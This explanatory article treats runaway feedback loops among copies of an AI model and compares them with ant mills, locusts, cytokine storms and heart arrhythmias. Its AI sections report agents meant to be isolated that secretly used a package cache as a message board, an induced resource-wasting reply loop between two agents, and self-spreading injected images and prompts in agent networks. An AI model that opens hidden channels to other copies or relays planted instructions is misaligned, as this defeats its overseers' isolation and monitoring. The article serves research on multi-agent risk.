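# Runaway feedback loops among many copies of the same AI model

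## What is a runaway feedback loop among copies of a model?

A runaway feedback loop among copies of an AI model occurs when many running instances of the same model pick up a small deviation from one another. The deviation can be a mistake, a shortcut, a turn of phrase or a plan. Each copy that adopts it makes the others more likely to adopt it too, until the whole group behaves in a way that the copies would not have arrived at separately. Something similar happens in an ant mill, where army ants follow one another in a circle and may keep going until they die of exhaustion.

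### What copies share

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). These probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers set by training. A copy is one running instance of the model. All copies have the same weights, but each has its own prompt (the instructions it starts from) and its own context (all the text it processes to produce its next output). A copy may also have its own memory, usually notes that the software feeds back into the context later.

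An agent is a model running in a loop in which it plans, uses tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter, and reads the results. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes the software around the model, which has parts that turn the model's text into actions, feed observations back in, and handle tools and memory. Two agents with identical weights can differ in all of these parts. They can also act differently by chance, because the software normally draws each token at random from the likely ones.

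The model's weights don't change while the agents work. In the simulated populations of *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (2026), for instance, agents change only through their prompts, their stored histories and random sampling. So one copy can affect another during a run only through something that enters the other's context.

### Three channels between copies

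The simplest way for a feedback loop to form is through direct messages. In *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) point out that when one model's output becomes the next model's input, deviations too subtle to notice in a single exchange can grow. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers tried to get agents to waste resources by prompting two of them, Ash and Flux, to relay each other's messages. The two agents kept replying to each other for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens.

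A shared record is any file, message board, count or environment that several copies both read and change. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists shared documents, code repositories, annotations and task queues as examples. Copies can also communicate through a record that nobody intended as a channel. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found one another through a package cache and used it as a message board.

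This kind of indirect coordination is called stigmergy, a word the entomologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced to explain how termites build nests without a plan. According to Heylighen's *Stigmergy*, an action leaves a mark in some medium, and perceiving the mark stimulates a further action. The second individual doesn't need to know who left the mark or be there at the same time.

*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) describes a small experiment that isolated this channel. Four agents each received a short arithmetic task and access to a shared store for intermediate results. No prompt mentioned that other agents existed. Two of the tasks were halves of one problem. In one run, an agent had to add up the digits of 861298 and multiply the sum by a number it was not given, which was the digit sum of a figure that only its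 partner had. Each of the two agents saved its own digit sum (34 and 39), checked the store again, read an entry it had not written and submitted the product, 1326. Pairs succeeded in 49 of 50 trials in one version of the software and 47 of 50 in an independently built one. When the researchers gave each agent a private store and changed nothing else, no pair succeeded in 50 trials of either version.

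An open channel was not enough to make agents running GPT-6 Astra read one another's entries. They did so in 50 of 50 trials when the prompt included the ordinary advice "check your workspace again before submitting", but in only 1 of 50 after the researchers deleted it. Without that advice, the agents still looked at the store once, at the start, when it was empty.

Later training data is the slowest channel, and it connects one generation of a model to the next. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives an example in which use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company had been training a "Nerdy" personality, and the automated reward for that style favoured answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited. The model began to use these words more often, and some of its output went into the examples used for further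 training, which strengthened the habit. The Nerdy setting accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses, but the habit also grew in training samples without that setting, at nearly the same relative rate. OpenAI also found many goblins in the training examples for GPT-5.5. It did not measure how much of the rise came from reusing output and how much from the reward itself, so the case doesn't show how strong the channel is.

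### Feedback, brakes and attractors

A howling microphone is a familiar example of the basic process. The microphone picks up sound from the loudspeaker, the amplifier makes it louder, and the loudspeaker sends it back to the microphone, over and over. This is positive feedback, in which a deviation causes more of the same deviation. A cough can be the seed, the first deviation from which a loop can grow.

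The howl stops getting louder when the amplifier reaches its maximum power. This limit is a brake, a process that weakens a deviation as it grows. Engineers call this negative feedback or damping. The pitch of the howl depends mostly on the equipment and the room, so a cough and a dropped pen can lead to the same tone. That tone is an attractor, a state that a process moves toward from many different starting points.

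Grüter, Schürch and colleagues (2012), in *Negative Feedback Enables Fast and Flexible Collective Decision-Making in Ants*, show seed, feedback and brake in one experiment. They offered colonies of the ant *Lasius niger* two identical syrup feeders. Ants that had fed laid a scent trail on the way home, and other ants followed it and made it stronger. When the feeders had many holes, the colonies concentrated on one feeder, and in 11 of 12 trials it was the one that happened to be ahead after five minutes. When each feeder had a single hole, latecomers could not reach the syrup, and the two feeders drew nearly equal numbers. The ants followed trails the same way in both cases, and the brake came from crowding at the single hole.

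Positive feedback can also occur without active recruitment. *Key Factors for the Emergence of Collective Decision in Invertebrates* notes that a group can grow because its members become less likely to leave as it gets larger.

In the training-data channel, text from outside the loop can act as the brake. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) starts from the idealised case in which a model learns its training data perfectly, so that

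P(t+1) = Q(t),

where P(t+1) stands for the next model's predictions and Q(t) for the mix of text in the current training set. Suppose one tenth of that mix is real text and nine tenths is output from the latest model. Nine tenths of any deviation from the real text then survives each round, and after twenty rounds about 12% of it is left. This assumes that nothing keeps pushing the other way. In the goblin case, a reward did.

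Whether a seed dies out or takes over depends on two related quantities. The loop gain is how much of the seed survives each pass around the loop, and the reproduction number is how many further copies each affected copy draws in.

### A working definition

The literature has no settled definition of a runaway loop among copies. Bisconti and colleagues come close with "emergent systemic risk", a collective property that tests of a single model cannot reveal, that arises from interaction, and that makes the system less safe, reliable or accountable. But this builds the harm into the definition, and the same mechanism can be harmless. A more neutral definition asks three things of a group:

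- Do copies respond to traces of other copies? If someone hides the traces, the behaviour should change.
- Does responding strengthen the trace? In the ordinary course of their work, the copies that act on it should make it more frequent, more prominent or more convincing to the next copy.
- Does the group depart from its independent baseline, that is, from what the same copies do when they cannot see each other's choices?

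In a runaway loop, the answer to all three questions must be yes, and in the arithmetic experiment it is yes for only two. The agents responded to each other's entries, and successes rose from 0 to 49, a large departure from the baseline. But reading a partner's number did not lead to more such numbers. Both agents submitted and the process ended.

An agent can also read a trace without responding to it. In the run described above, an agent with a self-contained task opened an entry that another agent had overwritten with 77, noted that the value was wrong, and submitted its own correct answer of 52.

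A chain of errors can also fail the reinforcement test. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* describes a hypothetical forecasting agent that misreads "10.5K units" in a chart as 105K. A purchasing agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, a planning agent rearranges the factory, and a logistics agent books trucks. The damage is severe, but the error never feeds back to the forecasting agent. The chain would become a loop if that agent then treated the increased orders as new evidence of demand.

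The same work describes a case that does form a feedback loop. When agents can see each other's opinions, each agent that agrees with a claim adds to the pressure on those that have not yet agreed, so the group can reach a firm consensus even though no member was confident at first.

The exchange between Ash and Flux is a borderline case. Each reply prompted another, and neither agent would have kept it going alone. But it didn't draw in anyone else and used fewer than 7,000 tokens a day, so it seems fairer to call it a self-sustaining loop than a runaway one.

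### What looks like a loop and is not

Copies often fail together because they received the same input. Identical weights with an identical context give identical output, apart from randomness in sampling. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* gives the hypothetical example of five fraud-detection agents, built on one base model, that all miss the same new scheme. The system then reports high confidence because the agents agree, although no information has passed between them. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (2026), a reconstruction of an episode in which agents coordinated on a public wiki, notes that similar habits among copies could also explain what looks like coordination.

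In principle, isolating the copies shows how much of a behavior comes from a shared weakness and how much from contact. If 30 of 100 isolated copies take a shortcut, and 90 of 100 do so when they can see each other's work, contact accounts for the other 60. Cutting off contact would do nothing about the first 30. The two causes can also combine, since a shared weakness may start the same behavior in many copies at once, and contact can then spread it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this in financial markets, where trading programs with similar strategies may all sell on the same signal, and their selling then moves the price they all respond to.

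A single agent can also get stuck on its own. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) studied agents whose context contained a tool call that had just failed, along with the error message. Given four candidate actions, the probability of repeating the failed call rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. Most of this effect (83%) came from the presence of the call's text, regardless of what the message said about it. This is positive feedback, but it runs through one context and would continue if every other copy disappeared. The six models in the study were small, with at most 1.7 billion parameters, so the numbers may not carry over to the models that companies run as agents today.

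Sometimes the fault is in the program around the model. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) define an "infinite agentic loop" as a path that keeps triggering costly steps with no effective stopping condition. They scanned 6,549 software projects and confirmed 68 such faults in 47 of them. Some of these paths can include handoffs between agents, but a limit that covers the repeated path fixes them, just as it does for a single agent.

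An attack is the hardest case to distinguish from a runaway loop. Hammond and colleagues describe work in which one doctored image, introduced into a network of up to a million agents, carried instructions that spread through routine exchanges. They also describe work on text prompts that make each compromised agent forward them. As in a runaway loop, the copies respond, the message multiplies, and the group departs from its baseline. But an attacker designs the message to spread, whereas in a runaway loop the copies reinforce content just by doing their usual work. The distinction is less clear when an attacker plants an ordinary false claim and the group reinforces it in the same way. Bisconti and colleagues accordingly treat spontaneous and induced instability as two ends of a continuum.

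### When a loop is a fault

A loop can meet all three tests without causing harm, and many loops are useful. Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues argue in *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* (2011) that positive feedback is often a fast and accurate way for a group to choose, provided its strength suits the number of options. Wikipedia grows in a similar way, as each edit prompts further edits, including corrections. In *Instant Software Factories* (2026), agents whose only memory is a shared board build and maintain software together. Some post problems, others post fixes, and reviewing agents decide which fixes to include. The reviewers help stop errors that other agents would otherwise build on.

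A loop is a pathology only when it defeats the purpose of the rule or task that drives it. Scent trails exist to lead ants to food, so a trail that keeps them walking in a circle is a pathology. By that standard, the goblins were mostly a nuisance. An unchanged loop can also become a pathology when conditions change. In earlier laboratory work that Grüter and colleagues cite, *Lasius niger* colonies built up a strong trail to a poor feeder. The trail served its purpose until a better feeder appeared and the colonies could not switch to it.

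## How does a good rule lead army ants to walk in a circle until they die?

Army ants hunt and move their nests in long columns. The workers are blind, so each one follows the scent trail that other ants have left and adds to it while walking. Very large colonies feed themselves by following this rule, but occasionally it turns a column into an ant mill, a circle of ants following one another.

### What the rule achieves

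Army ants raid without a leader. AntWiki's *The Ants Chapter 16*, from the standard work by the biologists Bert Hölldobler and Edward O. Wilson, describes how workers at the front move a short way onto new ground, lay a little scent and turn back into the crowd. Others take their place and extend the trail a little further.

*Self-organized lane formation and optimized traffic flow in army ants* (Couzin and Franks, 2002) reports that colonies of *Eciton burchelli* have up to 200,000 foragers and carry home more than 3,000 prey items an hour. In the paper's model, simple movement rules can sort this traffic into lanes that keep congestion low.

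A column looks like a wasteful way to search, though. *Directional raids by army ants as an adaption to patchily distributed food* (2018) notes that the front can be as narrow as a tenth of the column's length, so most of the ants run over ground that the ants ahead have already covered. Its simulation treats the narrow column as an adaptation to prey that lies in patches.

Most ants in a raid therefore have no direct evidence about where they are going. They rely on the trail, which works because one end is at the nest and the other is near food. The rule doesn't require ants to check that the trail still leads to either place.

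### Beebe's column

In 1921 the American naturalist William Beebe described an ant mill at a research station in what is now Guyana. A colony of *Eciton burchelli* had settled beside the station's outhouse, and the staff killed about three quarters of it with chemicals. The survivors still raided a small wasp nest that afternoon. Late that night they were wandering with no common direction.

At six the next morning Beebe saw a broad column heading for the river. He followed it down to the sand, up the bank and back through light jungle to the outhouse, where its two ends met on a fallen log a few feet from the old nest site. The column was six ants wide in many places, and most of the ants carried eggs or larvae, as they would when moving to a new home.

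The loop was 1,200 feet (about 370 metres) long. Beebe put the time for one lap at two and a half hours, and later accounts repeat that figure. But he also timed the ants at 2 to 2.75 inches a second, which gives a lap of between an hour and a half and two hours.

Heavy rain at noon nearly broke up the column for an hour, but the ants re-formed it when the sun came out. They were still walking at midnight. By the second morning many had dropped their loads and the column had slowed, and eventually it thinned to a single line. Then one exhausted ant strayed from the circle along the beach and confused the ants behind it. Several followed its scent instead of the trail to the outhouse, and the rest of the column followed them into the jungle. The surviving ants in the best-known "death spiral" therefore escaped, though Beebe never learned whether they founded a new colony.

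Nobody saw this loop close. The colony had just lost its nest and most of its workers, and the loop returned to a spot where the ground presumably held a lot of old scent. The case is therefore good evidence that a mill can persist for more than a day, but weaker evidence about how an undisturbed colony would get into one.

### How the trail closes

T. C. Schneirla, who spent most of his career studying army ants, analyzed another mill in detail in *A unique case of circular milling in ants* (1944). It was a circular column of the species then called *Eciton praedator* on Barro Colorado Island in Panama. The paper compares it with an earlier laboratory case in a related species, with processionary caterpillars that walk in circles, and with milling schools of fish. The word "unique" in the title suggests that even a specialist rarely came across a mill in the open. Scattered sightings like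 these aren't enough to estimate how often mills form.

A mill begins when a group of ants gets separated from the main column and its trail. The ants keep following scent, but now the only fresh scent comes from their own group.

Next, the line has to close into a circle. Sanford Porter, an entomologist at the US Department of Agriculture, explains in HuffPost's *Ant Mill Makes Swarming Creatures Commit Mass Suicide* that each ant follows the odour trail of the one ahead, so the trail closes if the leader loops round and starts following another ant in the group. The former leader is then a follower like the rest, and none of them has to step onto unmarked ground.

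After that, every lap strengthens the trail, because an ant that obeys the rule perfectly adds scent to the circle and makes the next ant more likely to stay on it. The ants also need to move the same way round, since two opposing streams would keep colliding. In Couzin and Franks's model, the movement rules can lead ants on a trail to choose a direction collectively, which may explain why the circling ants all go the same way.

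Scent alone can mark a circular path, without an ant ahead to follow. Topoff, Lawson and Richards (1972) tested trail following in *Eciton* with circular trails. They put trail scent dissolved in ether on filter paper above a turntable spinning at 78 revolutions a minute, and the ether evaporated in five seconds. Each ant then came through a short tunnel, so that all met the circle in the same way. They laid the paper over a template with 16 sectors to see whether the ant kept to the trail.

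Ants in a closed loop keep walking until they die of exhaustion or something disrupts the path. Interrupting them is not enough. In Beebe's column, the loop recovered after an hour of rain because enough ants or enough scent remained. The next day, when traffic was thin, one straggler broke the loop by leaving a trail that others could follow out.

### Why army ants still do it

Delsuc (2003), in *Army ants trapped by their evolutionary history*, looked to the ants' family tree to explain why natural selection has not removed such a harmful behaviour. A new study had suggested that army ants in the Old World and the New World inherited their way of life, known as the army ant syndrome, from a single ancestor. The syndrome includes foraging only in groups and moving camp regularly. On Delsuc's account, mills come with this set of traits, which the ancestor's descendants have kept.

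The family tree has since changed again. *Independent evolution of a living bridge in the old world army ant* (2026) reports the current view that the syndrome evolved separately in the two lineages. That weakens the idea that they inherited the trap from a common ancestor, although each lineage could have evolved its own. If Old World species also form mills, the more likely cause would be foraging by scent in dense columns, which both lineages evolved independently.

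A fix might also do more harm than the mills. Bonabeau, Theraulaz and colleagues point out in a 1997 review of self-organisation in social insects that selection can act on traits such as how strongly ants respond to a scent and how fast it evaporates. A scent that faded faster would presumably weaken a bad circle sooner, but good trails would suffer too, because a colony needs more ants to keep up a trail with a volatile scent. A colony that raids most days and rarely forms a mill could easily lose more from weaker trails than it gains from weaker mills.

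### When a trail starts to amplify

The reinforcement is easier to see in ants at a fork than in ants in a mill, because an observer can count how many take each path. Bonabeau and colleagues describe experiments with the Argentine ant, *Linepithema humile*, and the garden ant, *Lasius niger*, in which a bridge with two equally long branches joined a nest to a food source. The first ants chose a branch at random. The branch that happened to get ahead then drew most of the traffic, as with the two syrup feeders.

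Jean-Louis Deneubourg and colleagues (1990) described this process with a choice function. If A ants have already crossed on one branch and B on the other, the probability that the next ant takes the first branch is

P(A) = (k + A)^n / ((k + A)^n + (k + B)^n).

The constant k stands for the attraction of an unmarked branch. When k is large, many ants must cross before their scent has much effect. The exponent n sets how sharply the ants respond to a difference between the branches. Values of about k = 20 and n = 2 fit the bridge experiments. The function uses the number of crossings to represent the amount of scent and ignores evaporation, which is reasonable only for a short experiment.

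Suppose 30 ants have crossed on A and 10 on B. Then P(A) is 50² / (50² + 30²) = 2,500 / 3,400, or about 0.74. Branch A has had 75% of the traffic, so its share will tend to slip slightly. With 60 and 20 crossings, A's share is still 75%, but P(A) is 80² / (80² + 40²) = 6,400 / 8,000, or 0.80, so its share will tend to grow. The table shows how P(A) changes as the trail gets stronger and the lead stays at three to one.

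| Crossings on A | Crossings on B | A's share so far | P(A) for the next ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 75% | 0.55 |
| 15 | 5 | 75% | 0.66 |
| 30 | 10 | 75% | 0.74 |
| 60 | 20 | 75% | 0.80 |
| 150 | 50 | 75% | 0.86 |

In every row the next ant is more likely to take A than B, so earlier ants influence later ones from the start. Amplification is a stricter condition, because P(A) has to exceed the share that A already has. When A is ahead and n = 2, some algebra reduces this to

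A × B > k².

With k = 20, a lead grows only if the product of the crossings on the two branches is above 400. The product is 300 for 30 and 10 crossings, and 1,200 for 60 and 20. If the two counts are nearly equal, the tipping point comes at about 20 crossings on each branch. Ants following the same rule will therefore even out a small lead early on and enlarge it later.

The exponent n matters just as much. If n were 1, then 60 and 20 crossings would give P(A) = 80 / 120, or 0.67. That is below A's 0.75 share of the crossings so far, so its proportional lead would shrink. The same is true of any leader when n = 1 and k is positive, however strong the trail becomes.

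These numbers need some caution, because fitting a curve to the traffic on a bridge is not the same as measuring how an ant responds to scent. In *Modeling shortest path selection of the ant Linepithema humile*, von Thienen, Metzler and Witte (2015) revisited the bridge experiments with more realistic parameter values and methods from psychophysics, the study of how responses depend on the strength of a stimulus.

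Observations of individual Argentine ants fit the choice function less well. An ant compares the scent to its left and right within about a centimetre ahead, and its turning angle depends on the difference divided by the sum. That ratio is 0.5 both for scents of 30 and 10 and for scents of 60 and 20, so the ant should turn equally sharply in both cases. Yet simulated ants with this proportional response still form trails. The choice function best summarises traffic at a fork, and its threshold of 20 crossings shouldn't be applied to army ants, let alone to other systems. More generally, a group's response to a lead can change with the total amount of scent, even if no individual changes its behaviour.

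### Colonies that stay on the worse path

Reinforcement can also lead a colony to the shorter of two routes without any ant comparing their lengths. In *Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant*, Goss, Aron and Deneubourg (1989) studied bridges whose branches differed in length. Ants that happen to take the short branch both ways get back to the nest first. Their scent is already on that branch when the next ants set out, which gives it an early lead that later ants reinforce.

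The method depends on both branches being open from the start. When experimenters added the short branch later, Argentine ant colonies did not switch to it. Bonabeau and colleagues explain that the ants had already marked the long branch too strongly. Under the choice function, after 200 crossings on the long branch and none on the short one, the probability of an ant choosing the short branch is 20² / (220² + 20²), or about 0.8%. Nearly all the ants would therefore keep marking the long branch.

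*Lasius niger* does better on the same bridge. Halfway along the long branch, an ant is walking almost at right angles to the direction it needs, and it often turns back because it remembers the direction of the nest or the food. This memory gives it some evidence that doesn't come from the trail. Colonies that combine memory with trail following systematically choose the short branch. Even with this memory, the *Lasius niger* colonies that had committed to a poor feeder could not switch to a better one.

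A colony stuck on a long branch still gets its food. It has the strong reinforcement of a mill, but its path leads somewhere.

### What a mill needs

The mills and the bridges suggest five conditions. They are inferred from a few field cases and some experiments on other species, and each comes with a check that would work outside ant biology.

- **The individuals follow traces and have no independent measure of progress.** To check this, give them one, such as a remembered direction or a view of the goal, and see whether they leave the path. *Lasius niger* ants on the long branch do.
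- **Following renews the trace faster than it fades.** This requires two measurements, how long a trace lasts and how often someone refreshes it. Pharaoh's ants can detect a trail two days after another ant laid it, so a trail of that kind could survive long gaps in traffic. The traffic must also be heavy enough for the group to amplify a lead. Crowding and other brakes can prevent that.
- **The path returns to its own beginning.** Follow one individual, or one piece of information, and see whether it comes back to a place it has already passed. A long column that ends at a nest fails this test, however strong its trail.
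- **The group has lost contact with stronger traces from outside.** Reconnect it to the main column, or to whatever plays that part, and see whether the members leave the loop.
- **Those who stray do not take others with them.** Count how many individuals leave the path, and how many others follow each of them. In Beebe's column this condition held through the first day and night. It failed when a single ant wandered off along the beach and the ants behind it followed.

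## What other biological groups run away, and what usually stops them?

Ant mills are rare, and biologists have mostly come across them by chance. Researchers have studied three other runaway processes much more closely: marching bands of locusts, the immune reaction called a cytokine storm, and heart rhythms in which a pulse travels in a circle. As in the mill, each locust or cell follows a rule that normally works.

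### Marching locusts

Young desert locusts can't fly, but they can march in huge bands. A locust raised alone avoids other locusts. *The chemical ecology of locust cannibalism* (Couzin and Couzin-Fuchs, 2023) explains that when unusual rain allows a population to grow and food then runs short, the locusts gather on what is left. Crowding makes them more active and draws them toward one another, which keeps them crowded. Their habit of avoiding others normally stops this loop, but a food shortage overrides the habit. Once locusts are marching, their density has to fall by much more than it rose before they go back to living alone.

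A second loop sets the direction of the march. In 2006 Buhl and colleagues watched groups of different sizes in a ring-shaped arena. At low density, according to the Max Planck Institute of Animal Behavior's *Collective behavior in locust swarms*, the insects bumped into each other like particles in a gas. At higher density they began to march in the same direction around the ring. Later work often puts the threshold at about 20 locusts per square metre. The usual explanation is that each locust roughly matches the direction of its neighbours, and the errors average out when it has enough neighbours.

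Hunger helps explain why they keep moving. In a kilometre-long swarm of Mormon crickets in Idaho, researchers found that the insects preferred food high in protein and salt, which crickets are rich in. Other crickets were much more likely to eat those that the researchers had glued to rocks, Charles Q. Choi reported in *Scientific American*. In 2008 Sepideh Bazazi and colleagues cut the nerve that lets a desert locust feel contact at its abdomen. Those locusts moved less, and others ate them more often. In Princeton University's *What's bugging locusts?*, team member Iain Couzin called cannibalistic interactions "directly responsible" for the bands' collective motion. A locust does best to move away from those approaching from behind and toward those moving away in front. But by hurrying forward it threatens the next locust, which then has to hurry too.

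*The behavioral mechanisms governing collective motion in swarming locusts* (Sayin, Couzin-Fuchs and colleagues, 2025) disputes the idea that locusts match each other's direction. Couzin worked on both this study and the 2006 experiment. In Kenya in 2020, the researchers released marked locusts into wild marching bands. Locusts without antennae marched with the band, while those with painted-over eyes kept walking but in random directions, even where the band was dense.

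Locusts in denser groups usually also move in more similar directions, so the team used virtual reality to vary density and direction separately. A real locust walked freely among projected ones, whose density ranged from 1 to 64 per square metre and whose directions ranged from random to identical. The real locust's alignment with the band depended strongly on how consistent the projected directions were. Density had no significant effect, and a few projected locusts all heading the same way were enough to make the real one align with them.

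In another test, researchers placed a locust midway between two parallel bands moving in the same direction. Most locusts turned sideways and headed straight for one band or the other, rather than walking alongside them as they would have if they were matching their neighbours' direction. The researchers conclude that locusts pursue their neighbours, and that this pursuit produces a common direction.

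These experiments show how a locust responds to a band that already exists. The projected locusts did not respond to the real one, so no loop could form, and density may still affect how a band first starts moving in the same direction. Sayin and colleagues argue against this. They found no effect of density when they reanalysed the 2006 data, allowing for group size, and their simulated locusts produced ordered motion by pursuit alone. *Anisotropic interaction and motion states of locusts in a hopper band* reports that directions became less mixed as density rose in field recordings of four wild bands. But such recordings can't show whether density causes the order, so the question remains open.

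The march usually benefits the locusts, because it takes them away from bare ground, but it harms the people whose crops they reach.

### Cytokine storm

Cytokines are small proteins that cells release to affect other cells, especially during an infection. In a cytokine storm, the release gets out of control and damages the body. In *Cytokine Storm*, Fajgenbaum and June (2020) proposed three criteria for identifying one: high cytokine levels in the blood, acute symptoms of inflammation throughout the body, and organ failure caused by the inflammation.

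An immune cell that detects a microbe or damaged tissue releases cytokines, and cells that detect the cytokines become active and release more. *Targeting Inflammatory Pathways in Cardiovascular Disease* describes the shortest loop, in which the cytokine interleukin-1 switches on its own gene. Researchers showed this in human cells and live rabbits.

*The "cytokine storm" in infection and sepsis* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes longer loops. Cytokines make blood vessels leakier and stickier, so more white blood cells enter the tissue. T cells, which recognise particular microbes, join later and release a cytokine that makes macrophages (cells that engulf microbes) produce a second, larger wave of cytokines. Damaged and dying cells also spill their contents, which activate more immune cells, and this loop can continue after the microbes have gone.

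The immune response normally limits itself. Active macrophages release interleukin-10, which suppresses other immune cells, and regulatory T cells hold back the rest. A strong enough feedback loop can disable these controls. In a cytokine storm, high levels of inflammatory cytokines can make cells resistant to interleukin-10, regulatory T cells become exhausted, and many of the cells that could end the response die.

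A cancer treatment can set off a cytokine storm. In 2010, Morgan and colleagues described a case in which doctors had infused engineered T cells that all carried the same receptor. Many of the cells quickly gathered in the lungs, met the protein that the receptor recognises, and released cytokines. The storm began because many cells reacted the same way at once, and the ordinary cytokine loops could then bring in cells without the receptor.

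Using drugs to slow such a loop can weaken the body's defenses. Doctors treat storms after this kind of cancer therapy with tocilizumab, which blocks the action of interleukin-6. But interleukin-6 also helps the body clear bacteria, and the 2021 international sepsis guidelines recommended no cytokine blockers. The body's own controls can also suppress immunity too much. Fan and colleagues describe a period of weakened immunity, about seven to ten days after a storm begins, when patients are vulnerable to new infections.

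Cytokine storms can also be hard to identify. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many doctors blamed them for patients' organ damage. Northwell Health reports that Daniel Leisman and colleagues analysed 25 studies and concluded that COVID-19 does not cause cytokine storms. Fan and colleagues still describe them in critically ill COVID-19 patients.

### A pulse that circles the heart

A heartbeat is a wave of electrical excitation. A heart muscle cell fires when its neighbour fires, and then can't fire again for roughly a quarter of a second, which is called its refractory period. The wave normally starts at the heart's natural pacemaker, spreads through the muscle and dies out, because all the cells it could return to have just fired.

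In a re-entrant rhythm, the wave gets back to cells that have already recovered. Suppose that a scar lies in its way and the path around the scar is 8 centimetres long. Normally the wave passes on both sides, and its two halves meet and cancel out. But an early extra beat may arrive while the muscle on one side is still refractory. The wave then goes round the other side only, and may come back to where it started. Whether it can continue depends on

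λ = v × T,

where v is the speed of the wave, T is the refractory period, and λ is the length of muscle behind the front that can't yet fire. The path has to be longer than λ. At 0.5 metres a second and with a refractory period of 0.25 seconds, λ is 12.5 centimetres, so a wave on the 8-centimetre path runs into refractory cells and dies. If damaged muscle slows the wave to 0.2 metres a second, λ shrinks to 5 centimetres. The wave returns after 0.4 seconds to cells that can fire again, and keeps circling at 150 beats a minute.

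In 1913 and 1914, the physiologist George Ralph Mines demonstrated circulating waves in rings of muscle from animal hearts. He pointed out that cutting the ring at one place should stop the wave. Doctors now treat some re-entrant rhythms by destroying a small piece of tissue in the circuit.

A pulse circling through the heart doesn't get stronger with each lap, because each heart cell fires either fully or not at all. A single circuit is therefore more like the two agents that kept replying to each other for nine days than like a scent trail. In ventricular fibrillation, by contrast, waves break up and multiply until the heart muscle quivers and stops pumping. A defibrillator makes most of the cells fire together, so those cells are briefly unable to fire again and the waves can't spread.

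The formula also shows how a reasonable-looking brake can backfire. Extra beats can start a re-entrant rhythm, so doctors used to give heart attack survivors drugs to suppress them. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, whose results appeared in 1991, two of these drugs suppressed the extra beats, but 63 of the 755 patients who took them died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo. A likely reason is that the drugs slow the wave, which shortens λ and lets a pulse keep circling on a path that would otherwise be too short. The extra beats that remained could then start a loop more easily.

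### How working groups brake

Evaporation is the simplest limit on an ant trail. In 2003 Raphaël Jeanson and colleagues let Pharaoh's ants mark one branch of a fork, then tested how strongly the mark attracted ants after a delay. The scent lost half its strength in about nine minutes on plastic and about three on newspaper, so ants on newspaper would need about three times as much traffic to keep up an equally strong trail. These ants also leave a much longer-lasting scent, which they can detect two days later. Evaporation removes abandoned trails, but it can't stop a busy mill because the ants renew the scent with each lap.

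Pharaoh's ants can also mark a path as bad. In 2005 Elva Robinson and colleagues gave them a forked path with food on only one branch. Ants had left a repellent scent near the start of the empty branch, and others that met it tended to turn back or zigzag. A later experiment by the same group found that this "no entry" scent lasted more than twice as long as the attractive one. The repellent lets a colony turn ants away from a path before the old trail fades. But some ants must first discover that the path leads to no food, and a circular trail has no end where they could discover this.

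Honeybees curb recruitment with a signal given directly to the recruiters. When a swarm needs a new home, scouts that have found a good site dance to recruit others. In 2012 Thomas Seeley and colleagues offered swarms two identical nest boxes and marked each scout with paint to show which box it had visited. Dancing scouts received stop signals, a brief vibration with a butt of the head, mainly from scouts that had visited the other box, and tended to stop dancing as a result.

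The stop signal slows recruitment to each site, but it can also speed up the final choice. In the team's model, a swarm can deadlock between two equally good sites. When scouts for each site can stop scouts for the other, a small lead grows until one site wins. The signal therefore wouldn't protect a swarm from settling on a bad site. Scouts normally inspect a site themselves before they dance for it, which is a better protection because recruitment then brings in new evidence as well as new supporters.

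Individual mistakes can help too. In 2009 Audrey Dussutour and colleagues gave colonies of the big-headed ant, *Pheidole megacephala*, two food sources and then changed which one was better. The colonies switched to the better source, unlike the *Lasius niger* colonies that stayed with a poor feeder. In the team's model, the switch is partly due to random error, because an ant that loses the old trail may find the better food and start a new trail. Beebe's column also escaped because one ant strayed. Too much error would presumably prevent a colony from keeping any trail.

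Marching locusts are less likely to get locked into one direction because some of them stop. *Consensus Formation and Change are Enhanced by Neutrality* (Sontag, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed recordings from the 2006 ring experiments. The groups sometimes reversed direction, though large ones did so less often, and many locusts stood still during a reversal. In the model that fits these recordings, when two locusts going opposite ways meet, one may stop and later set off in a direction that doesn't depend on the others. Chance has more influence while few are moving. A lead of two is about 6% of 34 moving locusts, but 20% of the ten still moving if 24 stop. The model groups reverse far more slowly when stopped locusts start again by joining those already moving.

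The same team ran a voting game with people. In each round, players could pay to vote for one of two options, and everyone who voted with the majority received one and a half times what they had paid. Before the next round, they saw an imperfect sample of the votes. When players could abstain, groups settled on an option and sometimes switched to the other, and more players abstained during the switch. When players had to vote, groups either failed to settle or took much longer to switch.

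Some locusts also have a chemical defence that limits the cannibalism driving them forward. The Max Planck Institute for Chemical Ecology's *Chemical signal protects migratory locusts from cannibalism* (2023) describes phenylacetonitrile, a smelly compound that migratory locusts release when they are crowded. Chang and colleagues tested its effect by editing the locusts' genes. Locusts that couldn't make the compound were attacked more often, and locusts that couldn't smell it would readily eat others that released it. The experiments didn't establish whether less cannibalism also weakens the march. Young desert locusts don't use this defence, and Couzin and Couzin-Fuchs say the reason is unclear.

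### Where the cases differ

Locusts respond to what others do, and ants on a trail respond to what others have left behind. Copies of a model that read each other's messages and files are fairly similar. A cytokine storm involves no imitation. Macrophages and T cells respond to the same cytokine in different ways, and part of the loop runs through damaged tissue. A heart cell makes no choice, and information about the rest of the heart would not change whether it fires.

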